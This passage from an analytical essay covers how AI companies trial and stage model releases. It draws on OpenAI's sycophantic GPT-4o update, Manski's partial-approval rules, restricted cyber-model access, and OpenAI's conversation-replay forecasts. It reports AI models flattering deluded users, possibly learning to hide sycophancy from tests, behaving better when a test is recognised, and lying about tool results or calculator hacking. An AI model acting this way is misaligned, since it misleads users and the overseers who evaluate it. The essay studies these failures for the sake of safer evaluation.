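A short lifetime also makes extra weeks of testing harder to justify. Suppose the versions differ by a tenth of a point, each is equally likely to be better, and 1% of users are on the new version. After one week, the company picks the worse version about 25% of the time. If a second week provides as much new information as the first, the error rate falls to 17%, but the extra week is worthwhile only if the model lasts more than about five weeks. With half of users on the new version, the error rate is below 0.1% after one week.

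But some outcomes can't be measured faster. Office's Insiders ring typically lasts two weeks, partly because its measure of whether people keep using a product needs activity spanning at least seven days. Lasting harm to users also doesn't decrease when T is shorter.

A budget set per release also permits more total harm when releases are more frequent. If a company allows a loss of 5,000 good outcomes per release, users can lose 10,000 a year with two releases and 65,000 with a release every four weeks. To keep the yearly limit at 10,000 with 13 releases, the company would have to cut each release's budget to about 770. If the worst possible loss is still 0.5 per user, the first stage of each release could include only about 1,540 people.

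## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: harm the A/B test did not measure

A harm budget protects users only from losses that the company measures. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users, who liked it. The company then released the update to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them, even when they were angry, deluded or about to do something rash.

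### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, this update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

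Ratings like these come from the person who asked the question. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who has just described their business plan is biased when judging praise for it.

The update did well in offline tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its account doesn't give the size or length of the test. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that a handful of candidates reached the A/B test. According to four employees, one candidate, known inside the company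 as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because both relied on users' approval. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, which then raises its score in the test. Choosing among several candidate models makes this worse, because the most flattering one will tend to win.

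OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model by hand, which it calls a "vibe check". Some thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these checks, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company launched HH because the test results were good.

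### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. Complaints started immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of the answers users reported, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

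By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on 29 April.

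The old version had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so GG remained the default until August. Regret doesn't measure this harm, because it compares each version only with the better of the two. If both harm users, a company can choose the better one, have zero regret and still harm them.

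### Why a larger trial would have made things worse

In the example with 10 million users, suppose an update raises the share of weeks that users rate as good by two percentage points, because they enjoy flattery, but lowers the share that actually leave them better off by the same amount. The A/B test would then measure an effect of +0.02 when the true effect is −0.02.

The company now errs whenever the measured difference has the sign it is supposed to have. The minus sign in the error formula becomes a plus:

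e = Φ(+ρ√(m/2)),

where ρ is about 0.031 if outcomes vary as before. The table compares a trial that measures the true outcome with one that measures only ratings.

| Users in the trial (m) | Chance of a wrong choice, true outcome | Chance of a wrong choice, ratings | Expected regret, true outcome | Expected regret, ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | 59% | 83,000 | 117,000 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 75% | 49,000 | 151,000 |
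| 10,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 3,000 | 197,000 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 1,000 | 199,000 |

A company that tossed a coin instead would lose 100,000 good weeks on average, and no trial based on these ratings can do better. Kawato and Sakaguchi's limit of a third doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that a trial is at least as reliable as a coin toss.

Releasing in stages doesn't help if every stage uses the same ratings. Li and colleagues' algorithm would estimate a gain of 0.02 per user (a loss of −0.02), so it would increase the harm budget with each new user and expand the release as fast as its rules allow. Adusumilli's stopping rule would end the test early and select the wrong model.

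The measured effect is τ + b, where τ is the true effect and b is the error in the measure. Adding users reduces the noise but leaves b unchanged. In the example b is 0.04, so after a very large trial the company will approve any update whose true effect is better than −0.04. In the worst case, it loses nearly 400,000 good weeks. No trial size can then meet Manski and Tetenov's standard of 0.01 per person.

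If the company knew b, it could require a measured improvement of more than four points. It can also measure flattery directly with very little data. Suppose the old version flatters people in 5% of its answers and the new one in 10%. By the usual power calculation, about 430 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference, provided they come from separate conversations and someone other than the user judges them reliably. The company could generate these answers from a fixed set of prompts before exposing any users to the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

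A serious objection to all this is that somebody has to decide that the true effect is negative. Many users liked GPT-4o, and they protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people were still using it every day. A company needs a better reason than its own taste to overrule what its users like. But a thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it, and a person who welcomes support for stopping their medication can still end up in hospital. It is much less clear that the ratings are wrong about a warm tone that does no further damage.

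### Too fast for slow effects

OpenAI's rollout took about a day, compared with seven days for Apple's standard schedule and several weeks for Microsoft Office. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A longer trial could have helped if people tire of flattery. If the measured effect started at +0.02 and fell by 0.01 a week, it would turn negative after two weeks, but the average since the start of the trial would stay positive until the end of the fourth. A company that looked at each week separately would see the reversal in week three, while one that pooled all its data would need more than four weeks to see it.

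Waiting doesn't make daily return a better measure of welfare if the people who are harmed keep coming back. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people they had recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more. But it makes daily return doubtful as a measure, because the rate could rise when the model helps people or when they become dependent on it.

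### How much weight the testers' doubts deserved

OpenAI says it had to choose between positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few expert testers when deciding whether to launch. On the day OpenAI published its account, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that trusting the test results over those impressions was the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025). That is easier to see in hindsight, since some of the testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and a company that dropped every update a tester disliked would lose many good ones.

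Still, the testers had evidence about p, the chance that the ratings favor the worse model. Adding users to the A/B test doesn't change p, but the opinion of someone who has spent hours with the model can.

Suppose the update does equal amounts of good or harm per week, depending on whether the ratings are right, and that a week's delay would be enough to find out. If the update is good, waiting loses one week of improvement. If it is bad, releasing it does harm for w weeks, until the company withdraws it. Waiting is then the better choice when

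p > 1/(1 + w).

If a bad version would stay in use for 19 weeks, roughly as long as GG did, the company should wait whenever p is above 5%. Unease among experienced testers seems enough to put p above that level. But if the company would notice the problem and withdraw the update in four days, it should wait only if p is above 64%.

### What the wide release taught

The 64% figure is the strongest argument for what OpenAI did. Within days, real use revealed a problem that the offline tests and the A/B test had missed, and OpenAI argues that it can't predict every subtle change in behaviour before launch. If wide release always exposed such faults this quickly, and the harm were easy to undo, a company could reasonably launch first and correct later.

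GG is evidence against relying on that. Its flattery was less blatant, and it had been in general use for about a month before HH replaced it. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a stream of odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Users quickly spotted the crude flattery in HH, which was visible in a single answer. OpenAI could learn little from that same weekend about harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

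Some of the harm may also be permanent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the few days when HH was live, and the reporting doesn't establish how many would have happened anyway. But they are a reason to count a week of harm as worse than a week of delay. If a week of harm is ten times as bad, the threshold for waiting falls from 64% to 15%, even with a rollback after four days.

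OpenAI could probably have learned the same thing from far fewer people. A release to 1% of users would have reached about five million people in a week. But complaints grew partly because many people noticed the change at once and compared their answers in public. A person in a small A/B test may not know that they have a different model, and a thumbs-down doesn't explain what is wrong. Giving users a way to describe the problem might have improved the small test more than adding users.

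### What became of OpenAI's changes

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, and in some cases run an opt-in "alpha" phase before release. Alpha testers know they are trying something new and can report what bothers them, but volunteers may not resemble the users most at risk. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

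The promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations. The score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April, by rating a random sample of answers. With GPT-5, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

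However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the tests detect the same signs of flattery that training penalised, they could miss whatever flattery remains. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but expects such training to teach models to hide sycophancy better in the long run.

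OpenAI then extended its tests to emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced baseline tests in October 2025. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added long simulated conversations that adapt to the model's answers, which can expose problems that a single reply would not. With GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it also reviewed safety during live experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable answers about emotional reliance among real users, although the model had performed slightly worse in the simulated conversations, by a margin that was not statistically significant. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference between the two results.

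OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the flagship model gave acceptable answers in 95.3% of the emotional-reliance test, up from 91.5% for GPT-5.5. By then OpenAI was also replaying past conversations with a new model before release. But neither that report nor the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a sycophancy section among its safety, health and alignment tests. OpenAI may well still run such tests internally, but outsiders can't tell from these sections whether GPT-5's improvement on sycophancy has lasted.

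The mental health tests are an imperfect substitute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, criticises them for measuring only whether the model broke a policy. An answer can comply with every policy and still encourage someone in a bad idea.

It is harder to tell whether a behaviour problem would now stop a launch, since we can't infer from a good score what the company would have done with a bad one. The company still has commercial reasons to favour a popular version. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, but also that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users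 by the end of the year. A company that tracks both sycophancy and daily return needs to decide before a trial which one takes priority if the results conflict.

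## Partial drug approval: how many to expose when the outcome cannot yet be measured

Drug regulators, like OpenAI in April 2025, may have to make a decision before they can measure the outcome that matters. A patient with high blood pressure wants to avoid a heart attack, but heart attacks may take many years to appear, so a trial may measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, an early result used in place of the one that matters. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in much the same way.

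*Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that regulators replace yes-or-no drug approval with partial approval. While a long trial runs, they would let a limited share of patients have the new drug and revise that share as the real outcomes arrive. The share depends on how good or bad the drug could still turn out to be.

### Errors that more patients do not reduce

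In the United States, a new drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 takes about a year and involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 takes about two years with several hundred patients, and phase 3 takes about three years with up to several thousand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approves or rejects the drug. For approval, it normally requires a significant improvement in two independent trials. Approval raises the share of patients who can get the drug from almost none to nearly all.

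If the trials rely on a surrogate, the FDA can approve a drug that is worse than the old treatment or reject one that is better. Recruiting more patients doesn't make either mistake less likely. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from observing only a sample, from identification problems, which come from extrapolating to something the study didn't observe. Manski thinks identification is usually the bigger problem.

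The obvious remedy is to run trials long enough to measure the real outcomes. Drug companies resist this because it delays sales, and patient groups often want new drugs sooner. Manski hopes partial approval would make longer trials acceptable to both.

### Splitting the population

Manski illustrates the idea with an invented disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who doesn't get the right treatment. Doctors know that one of two treatments works but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, the whole population either lives or dies. If half the population gets each treatment, exactly half survives.

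The even split minimises maximum regret, because it limits the largest possible loss to half the population instead of all of it. Manski accepts that a reasonable person could prefer to gamble on one treatment. But the case for splitting is stronger if the disease arrives in two waves, since the first wave shows which treatment works. If the waves are equal in size, three quarters of the population survive.

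The same reasoning gives a formula for less extreme cases. Let α be the average welfare of patients on the old treatment, which doctors know from experience. The new treatment's average lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Since α also lies between L and U, nobody knows which treatment is better. Suppose a fraction f of patients get the new treatment.

- If its average is L, those patients lose α − L each, and regret per person is f(α − L).
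- If its average is U, the other patients lose U − α each, and regret per person is (1 − f)(U − α).

Raising f increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for f gives

f = (U − α)/(U − L).

The largest regret per person is then (U − α)(α − L)/(U − L). A planner who maximised worst-case welfare would give nobody the new treatment. A planner with a prior would give it to everyone if its expected average was above α, and to nobody if it was below.

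The fraction f depends only on the ratio of the worst harm to the best gain. If the worst harm is 99 times the best gain, f is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A company that will release an update to only 1% of users until it knows more is acting as if that were the ratio. For a company that limits the release to 5%, the corresponding ratio is 19 to 1.

### Revising the fraction as outcomes arrive

Manski calls his method the adaptive minimax-regret rule. Each year, the planner applies the formula to a new group of patients, using what is known by then.

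In one of Manski's examples, the outcome is how many of the next five years a patient lives. Patients on the old treatment live 3.5 years on average. Nobody knows anything about the new treatment at first, so L is 0 and U is 5. In fact 10% of patients who get it die in the first year and another 2% in each later year, for an average of 4.3 years, but the planner learns this only year by year. The last column of the table applies the regret formula to his figures.

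| Years since introduction | Possible average, new treatment (years lived) | Share of new patients who get it | Largest regret per patient (years lived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share falls slightly after the first year, even though only half as many patients died as under the old treatment. Because 10% died, the best case is no longer possible and the possible gain shrinks by a third, while the possible loss shrinks by only a quarter. The planner assumes nothing about whether patients who survive the first year will survive the second.

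If the early result is a good guide, the rule's caution loses about 1,500 years of life after the first year, compared with giving all 1,000 new patients a year the new treatment from then on. But if every remaining patient on the new treatment had died in the second year, approving it for everyone after one year would have lost 2,600 years of life before doctors found out, compared with about 720 under the rule.

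The wait can also be long. In Manski's other example, a treatment for a chronic disease costs $5,000 and patients' outcomes take 20 years to unfold. If society values a year in good health at $10,000, the treatment isn't worth its cost, but the planner can't be sure of this until year 18. Until year 14, the rule gives the treatment to well over half of new patients.

Manski doesn't think the United States would accept a lottery for treatment across the whole patient population, so he suggests renewable licences. While the phase 3 trial runs, the company may sell up to a set quantity of the drug, and the FDA recalculates that quantity whenever new results arrive. An expert board sets L and U. When the trial ends, the FDA either approves the drug and removes the limit on sales or bans further sales.

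Under such a licence, patients would get the drug because they or their insurers bought it, so only the trial would give a randomised comparison. If the trial never shows which treatment is better, the formula would require a permanent limit on sales, which Manski doubts that companies and patients would tolerate. He also concedes that the rule minimises the largest regret for each year's patients separately, which may not be the best plan for all of them together.

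Manski (2008) names two exceptions to splitting in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*: large fixed costs and moral objections that don't depend on outcomes. Both could matter to an AI company, because running two models for months is expensive and some people will object to treating otherwise identical users differently when one version may be harmful.

### A model with an unmeasured harm

Suppose a company with 10 million users finds in its A/B test that an update improves outcomes by 0.02 per user. It suspects a harm that the test doesn't measure, such as growing dependence on the model, and can say only that this harm is between 0 and 0.06 per user. Counting the old version as zero, U is 0.02 and L is −0.04. The formula gives 0.02/0.06, so a third of users should get the update. (This has nothing to do with Kawato and Sakaguchi's limit of a third, which concerns sampling error.)

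| Choice | Regret if there is no harm | Regret if the harm is 0.06 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Keep the old version | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Release to a third | 133,000 | 133,000 | 133,000 |

The largest regret is 0.0133 per user, regardless of the trial's size. Increasing the trial from 84,000 users to a million reduces the standard error of the measured gain from 0.3 percentage points to 0.09, but the harm could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.06.

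The company can reduce the largest regret, 133,000, only by learning more about the harm. If it could show that the harm is at most 0.03, the fraction exposed would rise to two thirds and the largest regret would fall by half. If it had to allow for a harm of 0.12, the fraction would be a sixth. Somebody has to choose the upper limit on harm, and a company eager to release will be tempted to set it low.

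A company could instead release to everyone with probability one third and to nobody otherwise. The expected regret is the same as with the split, but the company risks exposing all 10 million users to a possible loss of 0.04 each. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) proposes averaging the square of regret, which gives extra weight to large losses. By that standard, the random release is three times as bad as the split in the worst case. The criterion favours splitting even when the trial measures everything important. For example, a trial might record 100 successes and 99 failures for a treatment that is worth adopting if it succeeds more often than it fails. The empirical success rule would then treat everyone, while the squared-regret rule would treat 54%.

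Manski's rule also depends on learning the real outcome while the decision still matters. A drug can stay on the market for decades, whereas an AI company may replace a model within weeks. If dependence takes six months to show, the company will have no reason to move from one third before it retires the model. The results could still help it set L and U for the next version if the two versions are similar enough.

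### When the data cannot settle the answer

The formula treats L and U as known, but a real trial only estimates the measured gain. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2024) studies decisions in which even unlimited data may not reveal which option is better.

Kawato and Sakaguchi used admissibility to reject trials of more than a third of the population, but Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in the setting they study, every rule for turning data into a decision is admissible, including one that ignores the data. The same results are compatible with both a good update and a bad one, so any rule that releases more often does better if the update is good and worse if it is bad.

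Minimax regret still gives useful advice. In the example, the update's true effect is within 0.03 of the measured gain minus 0.03. Call that margin k. The form of the best rule depends on how k compares with the standard error of the measured gain:

- If k is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the company should release to everyone when the measured gain is above 0.03 and to nobody otherwise.
- If k is more than about 1.25 standard errors, no such threshold minimises the largest regret, and the company must sometimes split its users.

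The exact multiple is √(π/2). For outcomes as variable as good weeks, the trial reaches this point at about 1,470 users. In larger trials, the largest regret after the trial stays at k/2, or 0.015 per user. It occurs when the true value of the gain the trial estimates is 0.03, so the update could be better or worse by 0.03. A trial of 1.5 million users therefore has the same worst case after rollout as one of 1,500, although the larger trial does better when the measured effect is clearly negative or large enough to outweigh any possible harm.

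Beyond that point, infinitely many rules share the smallest possible worst case, and they can release the update to different fractions of users. In a large trial, one of them sets the fraction equal to the measured gain divided by 0.06, which matches Manski's formula. Another sets it by a smooth curve that never reaches zero. After a trial of 84,000 users with a measured gain of zero, this second rule would give the update to 10% of users, though there would be almost no prospect of benefit. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, among a broad class of rules with the same worst case, the first rule splits the population over the narrowest range of results. That seems a good reason to prefer it.

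### Harm to people who do not use the model

Giving a third of patients a bad drug does a third of the harm of giving it to all of them. Manski's formula relies on this and, like the regret formula for a trial, assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else.

This assumption can fail for an AI model. Suppose an updated model writes more convincing fraudulent emails. The fraudster rates the week as good, while the victim may never have used the model. Even if all the victims were users, comparing the two arms would miss the harm, because a fraudster on the new version can cheat users of either version.

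If this harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, the company can still use the formula by including the harm in its estimate of L. It would have to get that estimate from somewhere other than the trial. The company would need the same estimate to use a harm budget, since otherwise it couldn't tell how much of the budget it had used.

The formula fails completely when one malicious user can do all the damage. Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse the update, and the first to misuse it causes harm equal to 600,000 good weeks, the same total as a harm of 0.06 good weeks to each of 10 million users. A full release reaches about 100 such people and a release to a third of users reaches about 33, so the damage is almost certain either way. The partial release has a net loss of about 533,000 good weeks, compared with 400,000 for the full release, because the damage is the same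 and fewer people benefit.

Releasing to far fewer people doesn't help much either. A random 1% of users would still have a 63% chance of including at least one such person. If the company doesn't know whether the damage is possible at all, the minimax-regret choice is to release to about 40,000 people. This split barely reduces the largest regret, from 200,000 good weeks under the old version alone to 199,000.

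For this kind of harm, the company gains more from choosing who gets the model than from choosing how many people get it. A random group of 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including a malicious user. If background checks removed 99% of malicious users, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Without checks, early access could be more dangerous than a random release, since people who plan to misuse a model have a reason to apply first.

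### Releases restricted to selected users

By autumn 2026, the leading AI companies were restricting early access to models that are good at finding security flaws. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced access programmes for such models in September, according to *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (The Hacker News, 2026). Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes Google's programme, Fairwind, as limited to governments and trusted partners.

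Google gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 and planned to widen access through the Fairwind programme. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Fairwind has more than 650 partners, which must pass a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the models, and their use is logged. Google said it wanted to adjust its safeguards before a wide release. On 10 November it opened Carbon to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, which costs at least $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

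Manski's framework can justify treating such groups differently, because a planner can apply his formula separately to each group it can identify, using that group's own α, L and U. Security teams have a lot to gain from a model that finds flaws and are unlikely to misuse it, so all of them might get access while almost none of the public does.

Early access can also benefit people who don't have it. KIberblick reports that the security company Wiz used an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP on 19 August, almost two months before that model's general release. Website owners benefit from the discovery even if they never use the model. Fixing flaws before attackers get the model also reduces the harm a wide release can do, whereas an ordinary canary trial only helps the company predict that harm.

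As a trial, though, the first stage provides little evidence about average users. Manski (2009) objects to studying whichever population is most convenient when the policy will apply to a different one. Security teams use a model to search code, so their results can't show whether it flatters lonely people or gives bad medical advice. Manski and Tetenov's bound adds the share of people who could never have taken part, so a trial confined to these teams guarantees almost nothing for the public.

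The teams may not even be using the same product. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the first users of Argon had it without the usual safeguards, so their experience couldn't show how well those safeguards would resist an attacker.

The company can learn something about L from tests by skilled professionals. If they can't use a model without safeguards to break into a well-defended system, an ordinary user probably can't do it with safeguards in place. But if the professionals succeed, the company learns only that the harm is possible, not how often members of the public would attempt it or get past the safeguards.

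Some of this evidence doesn't require outside users. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google ran Carbon without safeguards on three outside cybersecurity tests, and that the model scored 88.2% on one that measures finding real vulnerabilities. A high score on such a test is a reason to restrict access, whatever the first users think of the model. Thirteen days with the defenders could add practical experience and time to fix flaws, but was too short to reveal harm that takes months to appear.

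The second group is made up of subscribers who pay for access and then pick Carbon from a menu in Google's search product, much as patients would buy a partly licensed drug. Even a perfect A/B test may not predict what happens when people choose for themselves. Manski (2009) gives the example of the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment in which 67% of children assigned to preschool later finished high school, compared with 49% of the others. If preschool were optional, and we assumed nothing about how families choose or how children respond, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. It would be high if the children who enrolled were the ones who benefit, and low if families tended to choose wrongly. Similarly, the company would need to know whether the people who pick a model from a menu are the ones it helps.

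## OpenAI's deployment simulation: how many conversations reveal a rare harm

A trial on a random sample of users can show how a model affects the public, which a trial confined to security teams can't, but only for harms common enough to appear in the sample. A trial sized to compare average satisfaction may contain so few cases of a rare harm that researchers miss even a large increase. OpenAI now also tests new models by replaying old conversations. No user sees the new model's answers, so OpenAI can use large samples before release.

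### What finding nothing rules out

Suppose a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of finding no cases in k conversations is (1 − p)^k, which is close to exp(−pk) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pk is about 3. A company that checks k conversations and finds no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/k.

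After 1,000 clean conversations, the harm could still occur in as many as 1 in 333 conversations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 clean conversations. If the company finds a single case in k conversations, the upper limit on the harm's rate rises from about 3/k to about 4.7/k, and ruling out the same rate takes about 950,000 conversations.

These numbers hold only if the company recognises every case. If its check catches only half, it needs twice as many conversations. The conversations must also be independent. Conversations with the same person are often alike, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than conversations with a hundred different people.

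### Detecting an increase

Many harms already occur under the old version, so the company has to find out whether the new one makes them more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people a week. Weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gives no newer estimate of the rate.

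Suppose an update raises the rate by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. An 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about 616,000 users per arm, according to the usual power calculation, which uses the sum of the two arms' outcome variances. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in the share of good weeks required only 33,000.

When a harm is rare, the variance of the outcome is almost equal to the harm's probability, p. Making the harm ten times rarer divides the variance by ten but the square of the difference by a hundred, so the trial has to be ten times as large.

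| Rate under the old version | Clean conversations needed to exclude that rate | Users per arm to detect a 20% rise | Users per arm to detect a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 431,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.07% | 4,300 | 616,000 | 33,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4.3 million | 235,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 86 million | 4.7 million |

Feit and Berman's formula gave the company with 10 million users a trial of 70,900 users per arm. At these rates, about 50 people on the old version and 60 on the new one would show signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 16% of the time.

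A company that only has to choose a version doesn't need a statistically significant result. If the two versions differed in this harm alone, a company using the regret formula would put about 750,000 of the 10 million users in the trial and expect about 70 avoidable cases. With the 84,000-user trial that was best for a one-point change in good weeks, it would expect about 330 avoidable cases. The weight the company gives each case doesn't affect the best trial size, because it multiplies the harm during the trial and the risk at rollout equally.

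The 0.07% is the share of users who show signs of illness, and many of them would be ill whichever model they used. It also includes false alarms, which OpenAI accepts to find enough real cases. False alarms make an increase harder to detect. If half of the flagged users are false alarms, and the update raises the number of real cases by a fifth but leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, the flagged rate rises by a tenth and the trial needs about 2.4 million users per arm.

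### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI announced a way to look for such behaviour without a live trial. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations with the old model, remove details that identify the user, and pick a user message at random. They then delete everything after that message and have the candidate model write the next answer.

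Another model then grades each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers that show a given kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. An automated audit also searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real answers from the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

A replay doesn't harm users, so neither Feit and Berman's formula nor the limit of a third applies. The company's computing budget and the number of conversations it is allowed to use limit how many it can replay.

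Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Someone with a sensitive problem may be more likely than average to use a temporary chat, so the sample could miss some of the people most at risk.

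Real conversations also help because a model may behave better when it recognises an invented test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results therefore come from forecasts made before the team saw the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

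The revision didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at launch, forecast harassment in 46.6 of every 100,000 answers. The revised forecast was 36.5, further from the actual rate of 63.4.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 answers.

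| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
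| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

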